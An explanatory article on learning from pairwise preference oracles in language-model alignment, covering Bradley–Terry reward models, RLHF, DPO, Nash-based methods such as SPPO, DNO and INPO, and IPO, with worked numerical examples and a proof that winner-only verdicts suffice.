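# Pairwise Preference Oracles in Alignment Training: Picking a Winner Without Expected Win Rates

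## Reward models and learning from comparisons

A pairwise preference oracle takes a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The oracle can be a person, a model trained on people's choices, or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. Developers use these preferences in alignment training, which adjusts a language model that already writes fluently so that it writes what people want. Usually, they first use the preferences to train a second model that scores individual responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Some methods train the language model on the preferences directly.

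The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes where comparisons fit in the training of current models. Instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning, where comparisons are mainly used, deals with style, tone and other qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

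A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x, written π(y|x). The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Alignment training changes π so that better responses become more probable.

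### Why people compare

The modern version of the method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People could also declare a tie or say they couldn't compare the clips. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers used 900 such queries, answered in less than an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward function.

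"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because, in the researchers' experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The paper also tested both kinds of feedback without human inconsistency, by fitting one reward function to the true scores of clips and another to comparisons computed from those scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

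For text, too, an annotator can rate a single response from one to five, but Lambert reports that common practice is to train on relative rankings. Some interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer one response, but developers often keep only which response won. It also helps that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models.

The winner of a comparison is only better than the response it was compared with, and both can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may favour a confident but false answer.

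### From comparisons to a reward

The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good responses. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. For each prompt, developers sample two responses from π_ref and ask an annotator to choose between them. Each choice gives a preference pair: the prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l.

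From these pairs they train a reward model, which takes one prompt and one response and returns one number, r(x, y), for the quality of the response. In practice it is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a number in place of the next token. The difficulty is that nobody has supplied any numbers to train it on. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, fills the gap by assuming that every response has a hidden reward and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

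P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the pairwise probability, the chance that y beats y′, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the probability that one defeats the other. As with Elo points, only differences matter, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction.

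Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed verdicts most probable. For one preference pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, the pair costs 0.13. If it puts the loser 2 points ahead, the cost is 2.13, and the next update raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's. After enough pairs the reward model can score a response by itself, with no rival in sight.

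All of this rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which Lambert calls a useful approximation that often works well. Human error is one known departure from it. Under the formula, the worse response's chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but people still make mistakes when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

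### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the policy always gives one response that the reference policy gave a third of the time, the divergence is log 3, or about 1.1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response the penalty is β(log π(y|x) − log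 π_ref(y|x)), so a response ten times as probable under π as under π_ref loses about 2.3β from its reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement and is fitted to responses that the reference policy tends to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty stops the policy from straying too far from the region where the reward model is accurate, and from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped getting better.

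### Direct preference optimisation

The pipeline takes a lot of compute because it involves training several models, and the policy has to keep generating text during reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss on preference pairs.

The derivation starts from the objective above. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

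π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

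r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy π in training in place of π_r, and the result is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

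The first logarithm measures how much more probable the winner is under the current policy than under the reference policy, and the second does the same for the loser. Each logarithm, multiplied by β, acts as the reward for that response. The difference between the two rewards is the margin, which measures how much more the current policy favours the winner than the reference policy did. The outer −log σ is the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, which is large when the margin is very negative and approaches zero as the margin becomes large and positive.

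β has the same job as in the KL penalty, though the formula hides it a little. Suppose that the winner of some pair should win 80% of the time, which takes a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1 the policy reaches that gap when the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 4 relative to π_ref. With β = 0.1 the same gap takes a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. A small β therefore lets the policy drift a long way before the loss is satisfied.

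At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The update is weighted by σ(loser's implied reward − winner's implied reward), which is above one half when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when trained without this weight.

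DPO has since become a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy also serves as one. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so its loss is right only if one reward per response can account for the verdicts.

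### Three responses that no rewards fit

Suppose a policy responds to a prompt with A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.6.

Ten rational annotators, each with a consistent ranking, could produce these numbers. Five rank the responses A, B, C; one ranks them A, C, B; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Eight of the ten then put A above B, seven put B above C, and six put A above C. If each query goes to an annotator chosen at random, the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

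Under Bradley–Terry, no set of rewards reproduces all three win rates. A beats B 80% of the time, so A's reward must be 1.39 higher than B's. B beats C 70% of the time, so B's reward must be 0.85 higher than C's. A's reward must then be 2.23 higher than C's, which implies that A beats C about 90% of the time, but the true rate is 60%.

Training a reward model on these verdicts still yields the rewards with the lowest loss. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts A's reward about 0.71 above B's, and B's about 0.28 above C's.

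| Pair | True probability | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.73 |

At the lowest loss, the fitted model's predicted number of wins for each response, added up over its rivals, equals the observed number. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 80 times against B and 60 times against C, for a total of 140. The fitted model also predicts 140 wins for A, but with 67 against B and 73 against C. The totals for B and C match as well. The model therefore keeps the order of the responses but gets the separate probabilities wrong, and even predicts that A does better against C than against B, when the reverse is true.

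More data or a larger reward model wouldn't help, since the three rewards could already take any value. DPO on the same verdicts would produce the same gaps, as long as the policy is flexible enough to express them. The fit also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If they compared only A with B and B with C, the rewards would match both probabilities exactly but give the mistaken 90% prediction for A against C.

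The best policy under the KL-penalised objective depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, not just on their order. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each of the three responses probability 1/3, the fitted rewards make A about twice as probable as B. Rewards fitted only to the verdicts between A and B would make A four times as probable.

The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often real preferences behave this way. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) raise a more familiar objection, that Bradley–Terry forces preferences to be transitive (if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C), while groups of people, and sometimes individuals, have cyclic preferences. The preferences among the three responses here contain no cycle, yet one reward per response still can't describe them.

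The alternative is to learn from comparisons without a reward score. Zhang and colleagues treat the probability that one response beats another as the basic quantity, rather than deriving it from a hidden reward. They assume only that the training algorithm can query an oracle to find out which of two responses wins.

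## What the oracle returns, and what an expected win rate is

In the formal definition that Zhang and colleagues give, the oracle answers a query about a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, with

z ~ Bernoulli(P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x))

This means that z is 1 if the first response wins, which happens with probability P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), and 0 if the second wins. This single bit doesn't show how much better the winner is, and the definition doesn't allow ties.

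The oracle may give different answers to the same query. If each query goes to a randomly chosen person, P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the share of people who prefer y₁, which is how *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets it. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same query also fits the definition, with a probability of 0 or 1 for every pair. The theory assumes that the order of the two responses doesn't matter, so P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), and a response compared with itself wins half the time.

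Zhang and colleagues distinguish between knowing the function P and being able to query it. An algorithm that knows P can look up the probability for any pair, while one with query access gets only verdicts and has to estimate any probability it needs.

### Verdicts, probabilities and win rates

The expected win rate of a response y is its average chance of beating a response from some policy π:

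P(y ≻ π | x) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y′ sampled from π

Suppose a policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.7 and A beats C with 0.6. A third of A's comparisons are with itself and count as 0.5, so its expected win rate is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.633. For B it is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.467, and for C it is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.400. The average over the policy's own responses is 0.5, which is true for any policy because every win for one response is a loss for another.

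| Quantity | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, z | Two responses, and chance | A beats B on this occasion |
| Pairwise probability, P(A ≻ B) | Two responses | 0.8 |
| Expected win rate, P(A ≻ π) | One response and a policy | 0.633 |

The oracle needs only the prompt and the two texts to give a verdict. Estimating an expected win rate also takes a population of rivals and many queries. If the algorithm samples a rival from π and queries the oracle once, y wins with a probability equal to its expected win rate. The average of n such verdicts therefore estimates the win rate, with a standard error of up to 0.5/√n, which is about 0.1 for 25 verdicts and 0.01 for 2,500. With 25 verdicts each, B and C would be ranked in the wrong order roughly a third of the time.

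The estimates also become outdated when the policy changes. If it starts writing C 80% of the time, and A and B 10% each, A's expected win rate falls to 0.61 and B's rises to 0.63, because B does better than A against C. B is now ahead, although neither the texts nor the oracle's preference between any two of them has changed.

A reward model's predictions also depend on the policy that supplied its training pairs. The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards for A, B and C matched each response's total wins, and Munos and colleagues prove that such a match always holds against that policy, but it can fail against others. Against the policy that mostly writes C, the same rewards predict win rates of 0.70 for A and 0.54 for B, which is the wrong order. A comparison model reads both responses together and doesn't have this built-in dependence, though Munos and colleagues add that with limited data it will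 still be less accurate on the kinds of response it has rarely seen.

### The preference game and the Nash policy

Without a reward for each response, it isn't obvious what the best policy is. Munos and colleagues answer with a game between two policies. Both respond to the same prompt and the oracle compares the responses. The first policy's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that its response wins, and the second policy's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The solution is the policy with the best guaranteed result:

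π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

This is the Nash policy, named after the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No other policy beats it more than half the time. Its own guaranteed win rate can't exceed half, because its opponent could be an identical policy.

In the running example, the Nash policy always writes A, which beats both B and C more often than not. The Nash policy changes when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any policy that always gives the same response loses two thirds of its comparisons against some rival. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons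 against any rival.

If instead 34% of annotators hold the first ranking, 32% the second and 34% the third, a reward model would score A slightly above B and C. A policy that maximised this reward without a KL penalty would always write A, though 66% of annotators prefer C to A. If the second group grew to 34% and the others shrank to 33%, the same procedure would produce a policy that always writes B. The Nash policy for the first of these two populations writes A and B 32% of the time each and C 36%, and it would change only slightly for the second. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash policy better reflects the diversity of human preferences. Their comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which would reduce the contrast because such small differences in reward would barely move a penalised policy from its starting point.

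The game can include a KL penalty as well. The payoff then becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The first policy is chosen to raise this number and the second to lower it, so each is penalized for drifting from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the Nash policy scores at least 0.5 against every rival, but that score includes the penalties, so it is a guarantee about win rates only when the penalties are negligible.

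So far, each game has ended after one response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) extend the game to systems that act over many steps. They compare situation-action pairs, weighted by how often each policy meets them in the long run. They prove that, under standard conditions, some optimal policy needs only the current situation, not the whole history. They also prove that finding such a policy exactly takes time polynomial in the number of situations and actions, as it does with ordinary rewards. They call this result surprising because pairwise preferences can express every reward function and also goals that no reward function can.

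### The multiplicative update

Starting with any policy and repeatedly training a new one to beat the last as often as possible can fail to find the Nash policy. With the three annotators, this process cycles forever. The best reply to always writing A is always writing C, the best reply to that is always writing B, and the best reply to that is always writing A.

The usual remedy is to take smaller steps. At round t, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its expected win rate against the current policy π_t:

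π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π_t | x)/η) / Z_t(x)

Z_t(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η sets the size of the step, with a larger η giving a smaller step. (Papers differ on this symbol. In Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, η multiplies the win rate, so it is the inverse of the η used here.)

A, B and C each start with a probability of one third. With η = 1, one update changes these to 0.379, 0.321 and 0.300, and the new policy beats the old one 51% of the time. With η = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.778, 0.147 and 0.075, and the new policy wins 59% of the time. The algorithm needs new win rates before the next round. After the η = 1 update, A's win rate falls from 0.633 to 0.626 because the policy now produces A more often, and A only draws with itself.

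This formula has the same form as the one behind DPO, with the expected win rate in place of the reward, η in place of β, and the current policy in place of the reference policy. Some methods therefore use the expected win rate as a reward, which lets them reuse existing reward-based techniques. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also derives from the formula a guarantee that the updated policy beats the current one with probability at least 0.5 + η KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), provided that training reaches the updated policy exactly.

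Each policy can beat the one before it without the sequence ever reaching the Nash policy, because the policies can form a cycle. Wu and colleagues prove a result about the average of all the policies over T rounds. With a suitable step size, the largest advantage any rival can have over this average shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. The individual policies may keep circling the solution, which is a practical problem because developers want to deploy one model, not a mixture of every past version.

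Adding the KL penalty helps. The update used by Zhang and colleagues becomes

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−β/η) π_ref(y|x)^(β/η) exp(P(y ≻ π_t | x)/η)

The first two factors pull the current policy part of the way back to the reference policy, and the third rewards responses that win. Zhang and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game, with the KL divergence between them shrinking at a rate of 1/T. They assume exact updates and a suitable schedule for η. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds, as did Wu and colleagues. That is too few for these bounds to show how close the final models came to equilibrium.

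### Why a win rate is not a reward

The choice between win rates and rewards matters even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Against a rival with a reward of 0, a response with a reward of 3 wins 95.3% of the time, and a response with a reward of 10 wins 99.995% of the time. The extra 7 points of reward add less than 5 percentage points to the win rate.

The difference changes what a penalised policy learns. Suppose β and η are both 1. Maximising reward multiplies the odds of the reward-10 response relative to the reward-3 response by e⁷, or about 1,100. One update based on win rates against the rival multiplies the same odds by 1.05.

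It can also change which policy is best. Compare a steady policy, whose responses always have a reward of 3, with an uneven one, whose responses have a reward of 10 40% of the time and −1 otherwise. The uneven policy has the higher average reward, 3.4, but the steady policy wins 59% of the comparisons between them. A policy that always gave the reward-10 response would be best by both measures, so the measures conflict only when something restricts which policies are available. Munos and colleagues give an example with such a restriction and note that a KL penalty can have a similar effect.

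Which behaviour is better depends on whether large rewards reflect real differences in quality. A reward gap of 10 predicts that the lower-scoring response will win about one in 22,000 comparisons. Annotators would normally make far fewer comparisons of one pair, so the reward model is mostly extrapolating. A win rate limits how much the policy can gain from such an extrapolation, but it also limits the gain from a response that really is much better, because a narrow but reliable win counts for almost as much as a huge one.

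### Nash-MD and the mixture policy

Munos and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent, the mathematical method behind these updates). It differs from the penalised update above in its choice of opponent. Nash-MD measures each response's win rate against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

mixture(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−β/η) π_ref(y|x)^(β/η)

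This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities. An ordinary mixture would be easy to sample from, because a weighted coin toss could pick which of the two models generates the whole response. Sampling from a geometric mixture would require computing a total like Z(x) in the DPO derivation, which is infeasible for text.

Munos and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the two models' next-token probabilities, rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, and samples a token. The rescaling depends on the text written so far, so the responses don't follow the mixture in the formula exactly. Munos and colleagues left the size of this error to future work. The method also has to run two models to write the opponent's response. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling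 all responses from π_t.

There is some evidence that the mixture helps. On a text-summarisation task judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, a model trained against an opponent with one eighth of its weight on the reference policy beat a model trained by pure self-play in 59% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, so part of that margin may come from the training settings.

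### How SPPO estimates a win rate

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates the win rates explicitly. It starts by taking logarithms of the multiplicative update:

log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = P(y ≻ π_t | x)/η − log Z_t(x)

The left side represents how much more probable a response should become. SPPO trains the policy to match the right side, where the win rate and log Z_t(x) are unknown.

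To estimate the win rate, SPPO samples K responses to each prompt from the current policy and has the oracle compare every pair. Each response's estimate is its average probability of winning against the K responses, with 0.5 for the comparison with itself. Wu and colleagues used K = 5 and PairRM, a small comparison model with 0.4 billion parameters. PairRM returns a relative score, which the logistic function turns into a probability. An oracle that returned only the winner would give a much noisier average.

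For log Z_t(x), SPPO substitutes the constant 1/(2η). The loss for each response is then

( log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (estimated win rate − ½)/η )²

A response that wins exactly half the time should keep its probability, one that wins more often should gain probability, and one that wins less often should lose it. In the running example with η = 1, log Z_t(x) is 0.505 and the constant that approximates it is 0.5, so the error is small. The approximation gets worse as the steps get larger. With η = 0.1, log Z_t(x) is 5.49 and the constant is 5.

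The experiments used a far larger step, equivalent to η = 0.001. In the example, the loss's target would then be a rise of 133 in the logarithm of A's probability, when a rise of 1.1 is enough to take A from one third to certainty. Minimizing the loss still makes winners more likely and losers less likely, but its target is no longer the policy that the update defines. Wu and colleagues offer a second justification that doesn't require the constant to be accurate. They relate the loss to policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms in which subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

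The number of queries grows with the square of K. Five responses make 10 pairs, 10 make 45, and 20 make 190. Wu and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts in each round, so even K = 5 requires roughly 200,000 comparisons a round. A small comparison model can handle that many, but using human annotators or a large LLM judge would be expensive.

Wu and colleagues also tested a cruder estimate, based only on the best and worst of the five responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by a GPT-4 judge, the final model's length-corrected win rate was nearly the same, at 28.3% against 28.5%, though the uncorrected rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. Training can evidently work with a rough estimate, but the test didn't show that it can work with fewer queries, because PairRM still had to compare all five responses to find the best and worst.

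### Direct Nash Optimization in theory and in practice

The method of Rosset and colleagues, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), also begins with the expected win rate as its reward. It removes Z_t(x) in the same way as DPO, by working with the difference between two responses. For responses y₁ and y₂, the theoretical version calculates a target,

σ(P(y₁ ≻ π_t | x) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t | x))

and trains the policy so that its own implied rewards, η log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)), give the same number. For A and B the target is σ(0.633 − 0.467), or 0.54. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no target can exceed σ(1), which is 0.73.

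Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute these targets exactly for a real language model. Their practical version samples several responses from the current policy, adds one from GPT-4, and ranks them by their wins over one another. It keeps only pairs in which one response ranks well above the other, then trains on them with the DPO loss, using π_t in place of π_ref. This loss treats every pair's target as 1. Rosset and colleagues justify the change by rescaling the rewards and η together, and they discard close pairs so the scale needn't be too large.

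Even the ranking in their experiments didn't require pairwise comparisons. According to Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 gave each response a numerical score, and the pairs came from those scores. The practical version uses win rates or scores only to choose the pairs, and the loss receives just a winner and a loser. Zhang and colleagues describe this version as online DPO, meaning DPO repeated on fresh responses from the current policy.

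## Why training can use winners alone

The practical version of DNO trains on winners and losers alone, but its loss only approximates the one in the theory. A squared loss can make this kind of training exact. If both responses in every pair come independently from the current policy, a squared loss with the same fixed target for every pair has the same solution as one built from the true expected win rates.

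### IPO and its fixed target

The squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method from 2023. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give its objective as

maximise P(π ≻ μ | x) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. It never changes, so IPO has a fixed opponent where the preference game has an adaptive one. The best policy has the same form as in the DPO derivation, with an expected win rate in place of the reward:

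π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ μ | x)/β)

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the case in which μ is the reference policy, so that a response's hidden reward is its expected win rate against the starting model. IPO never calculates this win rate. Its loss for one preference pair is

( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the winner. The loss is zero when this shift equals 1/(2β), whether the preference is narrow or overwhelming. The same two logarithms appear in the DPO loss.

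A case with only two responses shows where the constant comes from. Suppose μ always writes either A or B, and A beats B with probability p. A's expected win rate is then higher than B's by p − ½, however often μ writes each of them, so the best policy shifts the log-odds towards A by (p − ½)/β. In the dataset, A wins a share p of the A–B pairs, and each of these pairs pulls the shift towards +1/(2β). B wins the rest, which pull it towards −1/(2β). A squared loss settles at the average of its targets:

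p/(2β) − (1 − p)/(2β) = (p − ½)/β

This is the shift the best policy requires. The training algorithm was never given p, but the verdicts reflect it in how often A wins.

DPO also trains on winners and losers, but it aims at a shift of log(p/(1 − p))/β, which has no upper limit.

| Chance that A beats B | DPO's shift, times β | IPO's shift, times β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
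| 1.00 | Unlimited | 0.50 |

If A always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from π_ref, whatever the value of β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes this to DPO's implicit reward, which can grow until it outweighs the KL penalty, whereas a preference probability can't exceed 1. This matters in practice because datasets often have only one verdict for each pair, which makes every preference look certain.

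*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's limited shift may be too small to overturn the reference policy's ranking. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by about 148. If the reference policy made the loser 1,000 times as probable as the winner, a policy with zero loss would still make the loser about 7 times as probable.

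The fixed opponent is a more serious limitation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the policy that supplied the responses, so a different source of responses gives a different solution. In the running example, B has a higher expected win rate than A against a policy that mostly writes C. IPO trained on pairs from that policy would raise B's probability by more than A's, even though A usually beats B.

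### Replacing the win rates in INPO

The method of Zhang and colleagues, iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), uses the squared loss against an opponent that changes every round. It starts from the penalised update, written here without the prompt:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−β/η) π_ref(y)^(β/η) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η)

The symbol ∝ hides the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one response y by the formula for another response y′ cancels this total, as in the DPO derivation. Taking logarithms and moving all the policy terms to one side gives the quantity

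h_t(π, y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − (β/η) log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1 − β/η) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′))

Computing h_t takes six log-probabilities, two from each of three models, all easy to compute. When β is 0, h_t is the shift in log-odds since the start of the round. Otherwise, it is the shift from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Including the current policy keeps the updates stable, and including the reference policy limits reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward signal.

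For the policy that the update defines, h_t has a known value:

h_t(π_{t+1}, y, y′) = (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t))/η

That suggests an ideal loss, averaged over pairs y and y′ from the current policy:

E[( h_t(π, y, y′) − (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t))/η )²]

The loss is zero for π_{t+1} and for no other policy. Any policy with zero loss must have the same ratio between every two responses as π_{t+1}, and because probabilities add up to 1, the ratios determine all of them. (Zhang and colleagues consider only policies that can write the same responses as π_ref.)

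The ideal loss still contains two unknown win rates. INPO replaces it with

E[( h_t(π, y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η) )²]

In each round, the algorithm samples pairs of responses from π_t, queries the oracle for the winner of each pair, and trains the policy on this loss. It needs only one oracle judgment per pair, whereas SPPO estimates each response's win rate by comparing it with several others.

### Why the two losses have the same solution

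Zhang and colleagues prove that the replacement loss equals the ideal loss plus a number that doesn't depend on the policy being trained. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't move its minimum or change its slope anywhere, so the two losses give the same average update even when training stops long before the minimum.

To follow the proof, collect everything in h_t that concerns a single response:

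g(y) = log π(y) − (β/η) log π_ref(y) − (1 − β/η) log π_t(y)

so that h_t(π, y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′). Also write q(y) for the expected win rate P(y ≻ π_t).

Expanding either squared loss gives the square of h_t, the square of the target, and minus twice their product. The squares of h_t match, because swapping the two responses only changes the sign of h_t. The squares of the targets don't involve π. That leaves the products, which match if

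E[h_t(π, y_w, y_l)] = 2 E[h_t(π, y, y′)(q(y) − q(y′))]

Start with the left side. The oracle picks y with probability P(y ≻ y′), which gives g(y) − g(y′), and otherwise picks y′, which gives the negative of that. For a given pair, the average over possible verdicts is therefore

(2P(y ≻ y′) − 1)(g(y) − g(y′))

For a fixed y, the average of P(y ≻ y′) over rivals y′ from π_t is by definition the expected win rate q(y), so the part containing g(y) averages to (2q(y) − 1)g(y). The part containing g(y′) contributes the same amount on average, because the two responses have interchangeable roles. The left side is therefore 2E[(2q(y) − 1)g(y)].

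Multiplying out the expectation on the right side gives

E[(g(y) − g(y′))(q(y) − q(y′))] = 2E[g(y)q(y)] − 2E[g(y)q(y′)]

Because y and y′ are independent, the last average is the product of E[g(y)] and E[q(y′)]. E[q(y′)] is ½, since a policy wins half of its comparisons against itself. The expression is therefore 2E[g(y)q(y)] − E[g(y)], or E[(2q(y) − 1)g(y)]. Doubling it gives the left side, which completes the proof.

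The argument holds for any pairwise probabilities, including those that form cycles. It doesn't depend on what g contains, so it also works for IPO, with π_ref as the only anchor and μ as the source of both responses. But both responses must be drawn independently from the policy against which win rates are measured. Choosing the best and worst of several samples, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments, breaks this condition.

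### One update in numbers

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.6. Here η is 0.2, and β is 0 because there is no reference term.

The target for every verdict is now a shift of 2.5 towards the winner. For A over B, 80% of the targets are +2.5 and 20% are −2.5, so the mean is 1.5. The mean is 0.5 for A over C and 1.0 for B over C. No policy can match all three means, because shifts of 1.5 from B to A and 1.0 from C to B add up to 2.5 from C to A, five times the mean target for that pair.

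The least-squares fit is a compromise. Because the three responses are equally common, each response's fitted value is its average target against all three, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. For A this is (0 + 1.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.667. The values for B and C are −0.167 and −0.5. Subtracting them gives the fitted shifts:

| Pair | Mean target from verdicts | Fitted shift | Win-rate gap divided by η |
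|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.833 | (0.633 − 0.467)/0.2 = 0.833 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1.167 | (0.633 − 0.400)/0.2 = 1.167 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.333 | (0.467 − 0.400)/0.2 = 0.333 |

The fitted shifts exactly match those in the update, although the fit used no win rates. The next policy generates A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.573, 0.249 and 0.178.

The equality holds only for the fit over all the pairs. The verdicts on A and B alone would give a shift of 1.5, nearly twice the correct value. The comparisons with C add the information that A does worse against C than against B.

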